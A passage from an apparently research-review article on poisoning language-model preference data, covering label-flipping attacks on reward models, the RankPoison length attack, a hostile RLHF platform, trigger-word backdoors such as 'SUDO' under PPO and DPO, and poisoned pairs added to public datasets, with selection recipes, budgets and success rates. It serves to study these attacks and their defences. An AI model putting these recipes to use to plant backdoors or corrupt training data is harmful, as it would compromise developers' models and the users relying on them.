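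This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact size of the network. But the substitute also had three layers, and the attacker still saw every pair and label, so the attacker was missing little information. The rank-by-distance results are more informative, because feature distance uses no reward model. In this setting, it did better than reward distance on two robots and about as well on Hopper. The best rank-by-distance attack matched the best gradient-based attack when the attacker could flip 1% to 5% of the labels, and fell behind only with larger budgets.

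Success depended far more on the robot than on whether the attacker knew the architecture. On Hopper, the best promotion attack had a success rate of over 60% with 5% of the labels flipped and about 90% with 10% flipped. On Reacher and Walker2D, it barely passed 50% with 10% flipped. Demoting Hopper's best movement was even easier, and rank-by-distance had a success rate of nearly 100% with about 12 flips.

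In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues also flipped labels at random and found reward learning "quite robust" to this on all three robots, so an effective attacker had to choose the right pairs. But random flips are a poor model of an ignorant annotator, because anyone who can see two responses can judge which one is closer to the target.

### When more knowledge did not help

In tests on Atari games, the reward model compared sequences of screen images. The most successful gradient-based attack used principal component analysis to compress each image to 20 numbers, and used a substitute network to choose which labels to flip. It clearly beat a version that used the embeddings of a reward model trained on the clean data, even though those embeddings hold more information about the victim. Wu and colleagues point out that poisoning changes the embeddings, which the attack does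 not account for. Knowledge of the clean model may therefore have misled the attacker about the poisoned one.

They also built 4,500 training pairs from Amazon product reviews. With a neural reward model, rank-by-distance did much better than the gradient-based attack, with a success rate of 60% to 70% when 1% of the labels were flipped (45 labels) and 100% when 5% were flipped (225 labels). Ranking by feature distance, which requires the least knowledge, clearly beat ranking by reward distance.

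With a linear reward model, an attacker had to flip 10% of the labels to reach 100% success, and the gradient-based attack did somewhat better than rank-by-distance. This fits the theory, because the effect of a flip is easier to calculate when the features are fixed. Detailed calculation seems to help the attacker most when the reward model is simple.

No measure of resemblance was best on every task. Feature distance was the worst of the three on the Atari game Breakout and the best on Qbert. Wu and colleagues tried all the attacks, and their headline success rates are for whichever did best. An attacker who can poison a dataset only once has to choose a method in advance, and would probably do worse on average unless they could test the methods on similar data first.

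### Seeing only part of the data

All of these attackers could read the complete dataset. For the robots and Atari games, Wu and colleagues also tested promotion attacks by someone who could see only a subset of the data and flip labels only there. They plot the results as curves but don't state percentages, and they conclude that success falls "relatively slowly" as the attacker sees less of the data.

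Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose an attacker can flip 62 labels, about 5% of the 1,250 pairs, but sees only a random fifth of the data. An attacker who saw all the data would flip the 62 pairs most similar to the target. With only 250 pairs visible, 62 flips cover a quarter of them, including some that would rank around 310th in similarity in the full dataset. If the 310th pair is still fairly similar to the target, the attack loses little effectiveness. But if only 40 pairs in the whole dataset resemble the target, the attacker will see about eight of them and waste the other flips.

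The experiment reduces the attacker's access as well as their knowledge, because they cannot flip the label on a pair they haven't seen. Annotators are in the same position, so the test is realistic, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker who can change only part of the data would gain from reading the rest. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a language model.

An attacker also doesn't need to know every outcome that the reward model will later score. Wu and colleagues prove that an attack planned on a large enough sample of outcomes gives nearly the best possible result on outcomes in general. But for a linear reward model with 20 features, their formula requires a sample of about 1.3 million outcomes to come within 10 percentage points of the best result with 95% confidence.

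### Ninety labels in a language-model dataset

The most striking result came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset of about 30,000 pairs of answers, labelled by which answer is less harmful. Wu and colleagues built the reward model from LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Rank-by-distance had a 100% success rate for both promotion and demotion when it flipped 0.3% of the labels (about 90). The reward model's accuracy on test pairs hardly fell, and the defences Wu and colleagues tried did not significantly weaken the attack.

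They then used poisoned reward models to train policies with RLHF. The target this time was a randomly selected response, which the policy chose less than 1% of the time without an attack. The policy chose it 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped (about 300), 93.5% with 3% (about 900) and 99% with 5% (about 1,500). PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy writes, but this gave little protection here.

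These figures come from one run, so the difference between 93% and 93.5% could be due to chance. A random response is also likely to be easier to promote than the worst one in the dataset. The RLHF test used no budget below 1%, so it is unclear whether 90 flips would have changed the policy as much as they changed the reward model.

The dataset was also unusually easy to attack. Wu and colleagues explain that it has relatively few distinct prompts and responses, so many pairs contain identical answers. If the target response appears in dozens of pairs, 90 flips may reverse most of the labels on it. Where each response appears only once, the attacker has to rely on the reward model scoring similar answers alike, and would probably need more flips.

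Reward distance and embedding distance did about equally well on this dataset. As Wu and colleagues define them, both require a clean reward model, but an attacker can find exact copies of a response by searching the file for its text. For a dataset with so much repetition, read and edit access to the file may be enough.

Annotators have much less choice of which labels to flip, so a few dishonest ones are in a much weaker position than their share of the labels suggests. The larger collection to which this dataset belongs has about 330,000 pairs from only 70 annotators. Wu and colleagues calculate that four of them could poison nearly 6% of it, about 20 times the 0.3% that was enough for the attack on the reward model. But the closest 0.3% of the collection would be 990 pairs, and if the organisers assigned pairs at random, four annotators would receive only about 57 of those. If the honest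 annotators agreed with one another, they would outvote the attackers on these lookalikes by about 16 to 1.

### Teaching a model to write longer answers

Attackers may want to change a model's general behavior instead of promoting one response. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, an attack designed to make a model's answers longer. Kusaka and colleagues later carried out the same attack with fewer flips. Commercial services usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so longer answers cost more. The attacker can read the whole dataset and flip any 5% of the labels, about 16,500 of 330,000, but must keep the model's answers safe so that the developer doesn't become suspicious.

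RankPoison selects pairs in three steps:

1. Keep the pairs in which the rejected response is longer than the chosen one. Flipping any of these labels rewards length.
2. Score both responses with a reward model trained on the clean data, and keep the pairs with the smallest gaps between the scores, up to 25% of the dataset.
3. Flip the pairs with the greatest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

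The second step protects the model's safety training. By the same identity, flipping a label changes the clean model's loss on a pair by exactly the gap between the two scores. If the gap is 0.1, the responses are about equally safe, so a flipped label teaches the model almost nothing about safety. With a gap of 3, one response is much more harmful than the other, and a flipped label would teach the model to prefer the harmful one.

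Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the 5%, so their study is a second test of how much knowledge helps an attacker. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO in each case.

| Which labels the attacker flips | What the attacker needs | Average length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 63.1 | Not applicable | 7.4% |
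| Random pairs with a longer rejected response | Lengths and labels of the flipped pairs | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| Greatest length differences, without the safety filter | Lengths and labels throughout the dataset | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |
| RankPoison with a public moderation model | The dataset and a public model | 90.8 | 75.7% | 8.3% |
| RankPoison with a clean reward model | The dataset and a reward model trained on it | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

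The random flips all favour the longer response, so an annotator could do much the same by voting for the longer answer whenever an honest rater would prefer the shorter one. These flips added about 10 tokens to the average answer. Flipping the pairs with the greatest length differences in the whole dataset added 53, so reading the data made the attack about five times as strong at this budget.

When the attacker also used a reward model, the attack lengthened answers less but was harder to notice. RankPoison added only 23 tokens, while the share of harmful answers fell from 16.7% to 9.9%.

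Filtering with BeaverDam-7B, a public moderation model, worked just as well, so the attacker did not need a reward model trained on the developer's data. However, Wang and colleagues also used BeaverDam-7B to count harmful answers, so the 8.3% rate reported for this version may be too low. With this filter, the poisoned reward model identified the safer of two responses 65.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% when they filtered with the clean reward model.

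The value of careful selection varied with the data and the model. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, random flips barely changed the average answer length (42.5 tokens, up from 42.3), while RankPoison raised it to 55.1. With LLaMA-13B, a larger model, the averages were 68.3 tokens without an attack, 76.3 with random flips and 84.5 with RankPoison. OPT-6.7B, a model from another family, was harder to influence. Even RankPoison made its answers longer than the clean model's only half the time. The method also works for at least one behavior other than length. When Wang and colleagues selected pairs by exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

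RankPoison failed when the attacker had only 1% of the labels, and needed at least 3%, or about 9,900. That is far more than Wu and colleagues' 90 flips, but the two attacks have very different goals. Almost every pair in a dataset contains some evidence about length, so an attacker who targets length has to outweigh many honest labels.

The experiments also show that a poisoned reward model's length bias can be a poor predictor of how long the policy's answers will be. After RankPoison, the reward model gave the longer response the higher score in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5%. This left it with almost no length bias, yet the policy's answers grew by 36%. Of the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained for one, two or three passes over the data, the one-pass model had the strongest bias towards length, but the policy trained with it gave the shortest answers. Most of Wu and colleagues'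 results concern only the reward model, so a policy trained with it could be more or less affected than their success rates suggest.

### When the training platform is hostile

A developer who uses someone else's software or service for RLHF may expose the whole process to an attacker. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studied a malicious training platform that flips its customers' labels. The platform receives the full dataset and runs the training, so its operator has full knowledge and can change anything. Many developers depend on outside tools for RLHF, and TRL, an open-source library, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025.

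In their scenario, a customer wants to make a model produce less hate speech. The platform contains a classifier that searches the customer's data for pairs about hate speech. If it finds any, the platform flips some or all of their labels before training the reward model. It leaves other customers' data alone, which makes the tampering harder to discover. A customer who inspects their own copy of the dataset would also find nothing wrong, because the platform alters only the copy it uses for training.

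Entezami and Naseh tested the attack on 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, about 1,550 of which contained hate speech according to their classifier. They trained two small reward models, based on the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, and measured how often each scored the right response higher in test pairs with unflipped labels.

| Share of hate-speech pairs flipped | Approximate number of labels | Share of the dataset | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
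|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 390 | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 770 | 13% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 1,160 | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 1,550 | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Reversing a quarter of the whole dataset lowered GPT-2's accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, which a customer could easily blame on noisy data. The poisoned reward models nevertheless tended to give higher scores to a separate set of texts that included hate speech. Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2 with PPO, and scored the policies' answers with a clean reward model. The scores generally fell, and flipping a quarter of the hate-speech pairs was enough to produce a visible change. The largest version's scores instead moved closer to zero.

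Entezami and Naseh report these changes as distributions of scores, without an attack success rate, so it is hard to judge how much more hate speech the policies would produce. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The attack also makes little use of the platform's knowledge, since it picks hate-speech pairs at random instead of calculating which flips would do the most damage. They do not compare it with flipping the same number of labels across the whole dataset. An operator with this much control could do far more, such as replacing the reward model.

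## Experiments with annotators who plant a hidden trigger word

Flipping labels changes how a model behaves for all users, so a developer who tests the finished model may notice the damage. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a prompt contains the attacker's trigger. Earlier backdoors in language models had narrow effects, such as making a model write negative text about one person or company. Rando and Tramèr set out to plant a universal backdoor, which makes the model comply with any harmful request that ends in a secret word.

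The malicious annotator writes requests for harmful help, ends each one with the trigger word, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The annotator does not write the answers or need to see anyone else's data. Harmful prompts attract little suspicion because developers collect them on purpose to teach the model to refuse.

Hiring annotators would have been too expensive, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has 42,537 pairs. They picked pairs at random, added "SUDO" to the prompts and flipped the labels. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

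### Poisoning the reward model

Without poisoning, the 7B reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73.3% of about 2,200 test pairs with the trigger in the prompt. Poisoning 0.5% of the training pairs (212) reduced this to 42.5%. On the same prompts without the trigger, the poisoned model's accuracy was 74.5%, so a developer who didn't test with the trigger would see nothing wrong. The 13B model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 76.3% to 45.1%.

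An accuracy of 42.5% is still far above the level of about 27% that would result if the trigger reversed all of the clean model's rankings. The 7B model's accuracy fell to 28.2% with 5% of the pairs poisoned and to 27.2% with 10%. Six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign, gave similar results.

### Why the policy needs about ten times as much poison

Rando and Tramèr next used the poisoned reward models to train policies with PPO. They collected answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in the policy only once they had poisoned 5% of the pairs, or about 2,130, and it was stronger at 10%. The threshold was the same for the 7B and 13B policies. Rando and Tramèr report score shifts, not the percentage of requests the model complied with, so "success" here means a visible drop in the scores of triggered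 answers.

The backdoor weakens between the two stages because PPO can reward only answers that the policy generates. If the policy starts out giving harmful answers to 2% of triggered prompts, one pass over 212 triggered prompts produces about four harmful answers to reward, and one pass over 2,130 produces about 43.

The reward for those few answers is also unreliable when the attacker has poisoned only 0.5% of the pairs. The reward model still scores the safer answer higher in 42.5% of triggered pairs, and the penalty for drifting from the earlier model discourages any change. With 5% poisoned, it scores the harmful answer higher in about 72% of triggered pairs.

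A second pass over the prompts partly makes up for poisoning fewer pairs. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, two passes of PPO produced a backdoor where one pass had failed. This backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though the policy was trained on triggered prompts more often, about 2,550 times. The more reliable reward at 5% probably accounts for the difference.

An attacker who can poison only preference data may need to exceed even the 5% threshold. Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned examples in the instruction-tuning data. They say they did so for simplicity and that the attack works without it. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that on a newer model, Qwen3 1.7B, with clean instruction data, flipping 5% of the preference pairs at random did not produce a meaningful backdoor after PPO.

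A backdoor planted only in the instruction data did not survive PPO either. Poisoning 2% of 4,500 sample refusals, or 90 examples, made models comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger, but PPO with a clean reward model then cut this to almost zero. The backdoor survived when the attacker poisoned both the instruction data and the reward model, probably because the 90 examples teach the policy to write harmful answers after the trigger, which the poisoned reward model can then reward.

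### Random examples against the most harmful ones

In their main experiments, Rando and Tramèr assume an annotator who knows nothing about the rest of the dataset. They compare this annotator with an "oracle" attacker, who trains a reward model on the clean data and poisons the pairs with the greatest difference in harm according to that model. The goal, the trigger and the number of poisoned pairs stay the same, so this is one of the few tests that vary only the attacker's knowledge. A third attacker poisons only conversations about one topic, murder. The table gives the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

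| Share poisoned | Approximate number of pairs | Random choice | Oracle | Murder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 1,700 | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 27.2% | 26.9% | Not reported |

The oracle did worse than random choice at 0.5%, better at 3% and about the same from 4% upwards. Its lead at 3% may be due to chance, because the 13B reward model reached 29.5% with randomly chosen pairs at the same budget. On this evidence, knowing which conversations in the dataset are the most harmful gives an annotator no reliable advantage over the reward model.

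Attacking a single topic did take less effort at the second stage. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, all of them about murder, the policy learned to give harmful answers to triggered prompts on that subject, but seldom on others. The reward model had generalised much further, since its accuracy fell to 30.2% on triggered prompts of all kinds. The policy probably stayed narrow because every triggered prompt used during PPO was about murder. An annotator needs no extra knowledge for this narrower attack.

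### The prompts have to come back

Rando and Tramèr assumed that prompts from the labelling stage reappear in PPO, based on Anthropic's published description of its early work. This assumption does not hold for every developer, since OpenAI used fresh prompts to train InstructGPT's policy.

If the prompts are fresh, the trigger never appears during PPO, so the policy probably doesn't learn the backdoor, however badly the attacker has corrupted the reward model. The reward model would still be dangerous in a Best-of-N system, where anyone who typed the trigger would tend to get the most harmful candidate response.

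The attack's success depends on whether the developer reuses prompts, not on whether the annotator knows about it. An annotator would write the same prompts and choose the same answers either way, so knowing the recipe would mainly help them decide whether the work was worth doing. The attack also requires that the person who writes a prompt also compares the answers to it, and knowing this wouldn't change what the annotator does either. Rando and Tramèr mention that a developer could give these two jobs to different people, in which case a lone attacker could add the trigger but not vote on the result.

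### Choosing examples for DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so the attacker's prompts always reach it. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset and the same kind of attack, adding a trigger to the end of the prompt and flipping the label. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each.

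Their most successful attacker first trains a policy with DPO on the clean data and then gives each pair the score

s = β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)),

where π is the clean policy and π_ref is again the model before DPO. A high score means that the clean policy has learned to agree strongly with the honest label. The attacker poisons the highest-scoring pairs.

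Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that this works because it makes the clean policy as wrong as possible. A flipped label has a weight of 0.95 for the clean policy if s is 3, and 0.5 if s is 0. But the developer's training starts from the reference model, for which s is 0 on every pair, so all the flipped labels begin with the same weight. High scores may also help simply by picking out pairs in which one response is plainly harmful and the other plainly safe.

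To calculate the scores, the attacker needs full knowledge, meaning the preference data, the starting model's weights and the training method, plus enough computing power to run the training. A hired annotator almost never has full knowledge. Someone who edits a public dataset could have it if they correctly guess which open model a developer will train.

The main result is that 0.5% of the data, chosen by score, poisons a model about as well as 4% to 5% chosen at random. One measure that supports this is GPT-4's rating of how harmful Llama 2's answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the average rating was 3.42 with 0.5% chosen by score and 3.43 with 4% chosen at random. A longer version of the paper, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), gives results for all three models on a second measure, which is how much the trigger changes a clean reward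 model's score.

| Model, after five passes | 0.5% random | 0.5% by score | 1% by score | 4% random | 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

On this measure, poisoning 1% of the pairs, chosen by score, roughly matches or beats poisoning 4% chosen at random for all three models, while 0.5% chosen by score falls short for all three. Full knowledge therefore reduces the number of pairs the attacker must poison by a factor of about four, from some 1,700 to 425. The reduction also depends on how long the developer trains, and many developers make only one pass. After two passes, 0.5% chosen by score had no more effect on Mistral than 0.5% chosen at random (0.29 against 0.35), although 1% chosen by score already worked well (3.59).

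More elaborate ways of selecting pairs did not improve the attack further. Selecting them by the direction of their gradients, which takes more computation and more detailed information about the model, beat random choice but did worse than the simple score. When Pathmanathan and colleagues used gradients to narrow a large set of high-scoring pairs down to 0.5% of the data, the effect on Mistral after five passes fell from 1.62 to 0.55. Spreading the poisoned pairs across different kinds of harm did not help either.

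A lower β made the backdoor stronger, because it lets the policy move further from the reference model.

An attacker who guesses the wrong model would choose mostly different pairs. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The 22% overlap is far more than chance would produce, and Pathmanathan and colleagues think it could allow attacks on closed models through an open substitute. But they measured only the overlap, and pairs that score highly for one model might still work on another without ranking at the top for it.

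A later attack requires less information about the data. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Their attacker has the public starting weights and contributes new pairs with correct labels and imperceptibly altered images. The alterations make the gradient of each pair point towards the attacker's goal, such as making the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attack needs no trigger and succeeded in up to 98% of cases with 2% of the data poisoned. It also needs no policy trained on the developer's own data, because the attacker approximates the effect of training with a single step from the public weights.

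### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast the 0.5% poisoning that was enough for DPO with the 4% or more that PPO requires. But the two attacks differed in more than the training method, since the DPO attacker had full knowledge and the PPO attacker chose pairs at random. In the longer version of their paper, they found no extra weakness in DPO when both attackers chose at random. Both methods needed about 4% to 5%, and a direct comparison at 10% gave similar results. However, 10% is well above either threshold, so that comparison would make it hard to see whether one method fails more easily.

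*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found a large difference between DPO and PPO. With clean instruction data and random flips, poisoning 2% of the pairs gave the attack a 100% success rate on Qwen3 1.7B after DPO, while poisoning 5% had almost no effect after PPO.

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the trigger had only a small effect. They poisoned 1% of the data, limited the attack to violent requests, and also poisoned the earlier instruction stage. They measured how often the models gave harmful answers to violent requests ending in "SUDO", and to those ending in an angry phrase that had not appeared in training. The second figure roughly indicates how often the models would have answered harmfully without the trigger.

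| Model | Method | Harmful answers with "SUDO" | Harmful answers with an unfamiliar angry phrase | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | DPO | 67.5% | 38.8% | 28.7 |
| Gemma-2B | PPO | 62.5% | 42.0% | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 66.0% | 39.9% | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PPO | 62.3% | 43.7% | 18.6 |

These results also show a backdoor surviving PPO at a fifth of Rando and Tramèr's threshold. The narrower subject may partly explain this, as it did for the prompts about murder. The two studies also measure success differently, and a 20-point difference in harmful answers might be hard to see in a plot of reward scores.

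The state of the policy before preference training could explain why the difference between PPO and DPO is sometimes small and sometimes large. If the instruction data were poisoned, the policy already writes some harmful answers after the trigger, so PPO can reinforce them and does nearly as badly as DPO. If the data were clean, PPO rarely encounters such an answer. DPO doesn't need the policy to write one, because the harmful response is in the training pair and each update raises its probability relative to the safe one. On this view, PPO loses most of the signal from a flipped label in the reward model and the policy's own writing, and DPO bypasses both. No study has yet tested this by varying the method and the instruction data together across several budgets and models.

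The same difference might explain why informed selection of pairs to poison helped attacks on DPO but not on PPO. Rando and Tramèr's oracle and the DPO score select pairs in much the same way, by how strongly a clean model agrees with the honest label. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages make this kind of selection less effective.

Even under DPO, a model can learn to favour the attacker's responses without reliably writing such responses itself. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models on data with 10% poisoned pairs. The models then favoured the attacker's response in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. On new prompts, they wrote the kind of answer the attacker wanted much less often than those percentages. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses,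 which it can do by making the rejected response less likely while the chosen one remains improbable.

### Choosing the trigger instead of the examples

A secret trigger word is useful only to people who know it. Dutta and colleagues wanted a backdoor that ordinary users would set off by accident, so they used angry remarks as triggers. A user who made a violent request in a rage would get help with it. The attack works only if the model responds to anger in general, including phrases it has not seen in training.

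The attacker chooses the phrases from a collection of 4,700 by converting each one into an embedding, grouping similar ones, and taking the most typical phrase from each group. Dutta and colleagues compared this with picking the same number of phrases at random. They also tested an attacker who had no access to the victim model, Llama-3.2-1B trained with DPO, and took the embeddings from OPT-1.3B instead.

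| How the attacker chooses the phrases | Harmful answers, 1% poisoned | Harmful answers, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.8% | 63.0% |
| With embeddings from the wrong model | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| With embeddings from the victim's base model | 56.0% | 75.8% |

All three attackers have the same budget and goal, so the table shows the effect of what each one knows. Careful selection with the wrong model added about seven percentage points, and access to the right model added another five or six. An attacker who did not know the victim's architecture therefore kept more than half of the benefit. Anyone can download an open model such as OPT-1.3B, so most of this advantage requires effort and technical skill but no inside information.

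### Later work on poisoned reward models, and the size of the models

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied one of the poisoned models that Rando and Tramèr released, the 7B reward model with 10% poisoned data. A classifier that read the model's raw internal activations distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with only 54.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 92.7% when a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into more distinct features, processed them first. Suppressing the features most associated with the trigger restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of triggered pairs, so the trigger seems to act through a fairly small set of features. Both methods learned from examples that contained the trigger, which a developer who didn't suspect an attack would not have.

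Giving up preference data does not rule out backdoors. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted one through the training data for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which involves no reward model. The attacker has to get examples into that training data, which a dishonest rater could not do by voting.

The models in the main trigger experiments are small, and many are old. Rando and Tramèr's largest was the 13B version of Llama 2, which came out in 2023, and the later comparisons of DPO and PPO used models of at most about 8 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr found no sign that the 13B model resisted better than the 7B one, but a twofold difference in size is weak evidence about models many times larger. They also used answers from Anthropic's models, not from the models they were training. A developer who collects fresh comparisons during training would show annotators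 the current model's answers. As that model became safer, a dishonest annotator would find fewer harmful answers to vote for.

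## Experiments that add poisoned pairs to public preference datasets

Rando and Tramèr's annotator chose between answers that someone else had written, so the harmful text already had to be in the pair. An attacker who adds rows to a public dataset can write the answers too. For example, they can write one that advertises a soft drink, pair it with a worse answer and mark their own as preferred. They can also read the honest rows first and copy their prompts, length and style. They have data knowledge but may know nothing about who will train on the file.

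### From a public file to a trained model

Public preference datasets come from different sources. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's annotators talked to its models and chose between two replies, producing 160,800 training pairs. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) consists of questions and answers from Reddit forums, with preferences inferred from up- and downvotes. Its 349,000 training pairs come from only 39,000 posts, about nine per post, so one popular answer can win several comparisons. Anyone on Reddit can answer and vote, so in principle an attacker could influence such a dataset before anyone compiles it. The same is true of the votes that comparison sites have released. The experiments below instead add poisoned rows to a finished dataset.

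*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually don't know the full history of the preference data they use. They can easily see whether a dataset improves their model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* argues that an attacker can exploit this by publishing data that raises scores on a popular test and also plants a backdoor. In its experiment with preference data, one model's helpfulness score rose from 58.2% to 76.5% after training on a poisoned version of HH-RLHF. But the first score was measured before any preference training, and 90% of the pairs were clean, so the clean pairs may account for the whole gain. The experiments also did not test whether developers would adopt the data.

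Image generators increasingly depend on preference data too. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 generators released since mid-2023. All five with public technical reports from August 2025 onwards used RLHF. Five earlier ones had not reported using it, and it is unclear whether the other four did. Developers crowdsource much of the data. Labelling platforms mix in questions with known answers and give each rater a trust score, and some developers then keep the pairs with the clearest preferences, best-written prompts and most variety. These checks catch careless raters, but a malicious contributor can pass them by submitting clear, well-written pairs. Some developers have replaced human raters with AI judges. Duan and colleagues assume that an attacker can join the crowdsourced workforce, but say they cannot verify this.

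### Writing the winning answer

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest detailed study of this kind of attacker. The attacker wants a model to mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative way. They can read the dataset and add complete pairs, but cannot change existing rows or control training.

To produce the poisoned answers, Baumgärtner and colleagues gave the language model PaLM 2 the winning answer from an existing pair and asked for a similar one that mentioned the subject with the right sentiment. They discarded any rewrite more than 1.5 times as long as the original. They then built three kinds of pair:

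- **Poison over rejected.** The attacker's answer beats the answer that lost in the original pair. This teaches the reward model to favour mentions of the subject.
- **Poison over contrast.** The attacker's answer beats one that mentions the subject with the opposite sentiment.
- **Rejected over contrast.** The original losing answer, which normally doesn't mention the subject, beats the mention with the opposite sentiment. This teaches the reward model that no mention is better than the wrong kind.

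The experiments added 3,500 poisoned pairs to SHP's 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to a 44,000-pair subset of HH-RLHF (4.6%). The table gives the share of test pairs in which the 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the first answer higher, averaged over six subjects and both sentiments.

| Comparison | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer against the original winner | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |
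| Attacker's answer against the opposite sentiment | 49.7% | 91.9% | 49.3% | 91.7% |
| Original winner against the original loser | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |

For each combination of dataset and sentiment, the poisoned models ranked the attacker's answer above the original winner in 80% to 95% of pairs, although no training pair had made that comparison. The last row shows why a developer would not detect the poisoning with a routine accuracy test. On SHP, the clean reward model already ranked the attacker's answer higher in 65% of pairs, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more polished prose than Reddit users do. Poisoning therefore added about 25 percentage points on SHP, compared with 66 on HH-RLHF.

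The contrast pairs gave the attacker control over sentiment. When Baumgärtner and colleagues left them out on HH-RLHF, the reward model favoured the attacker's answer over the original winner 99.6% of the time, but it favoured mentions with the wrong sentiment just as strongly. When they kept all three kinds of pair but halved the total from 2,000 to 1,000, the preference for the attacker's answers hardly changed from its level with the full set, at 86.2%, but the model's ability to tell the two sentiments apart fell to 57.5%, not far above chance. An attacker who only wants more mentions therefore needs fewer pairs than one who also wants to control their sentiment.

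The poisoning also affected subjects similar to the target. After the attack promoting Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, the reward model favoured the attacker's answers over the original winners in 97.0% of pairs, and it still did so in 86.4% when Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced the brand with Pepsi, its main competitor.

### Growth over repeated rounds

The developer in this experiment used the poisoned file twice, first to train an 11-billion-parameter language model to imitate the winning answers and then to train the reward model. The attacker's answers made up 5.1% of the examples the language model imitated for SHP and 2.3% for HH-RLHF. In each of three rounds, the language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the developer trained it to imitate the ones the reward model scored highest. Each round therefore made answers that the reward model scored highly more common in the next, whereas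 plain Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged.

The table shows how often the top-ranked answer to a test prompt mentioned the subject with the intended sentiment.

| Dataset | Subject and sentiment | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Refugees, positive | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Antifa, negative | 1.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 55.7% |
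| HH-RLHF | Pfizer, negative | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| SHP | Shell, positive | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| SHP | Refugees, positive | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| SHP | Coca-Cola, positive | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10%. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Positive mentions were easier to plant than negative ones and reached over 99% for all six subjects on HH-RLHF.

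The poisoned reward model ranked the answers, so these figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user would have seen a mention in the early rounds. When a clean reward model ranked the same answers, it seldom picked one with a mention until most of them contained one. This is why the paper suggests using separate data for the two stages as a defence.

Attacks could fail even when the reward model was strongly poisoned. The reward model for Coca-Cola on SHP scored the attacker's answers above the original winners 94% of the time, yet the mention rate never exceeded 6.1%. The starting rate also seems to have mattered, since all 12 attacks that started with a mention rate above 5.3% succeeded, compared with six of the other 12. A low starting rate also weakened Rando and Tramèr's backdoor under PPO, because a reward model can only reinforce answers that the policy already writes.

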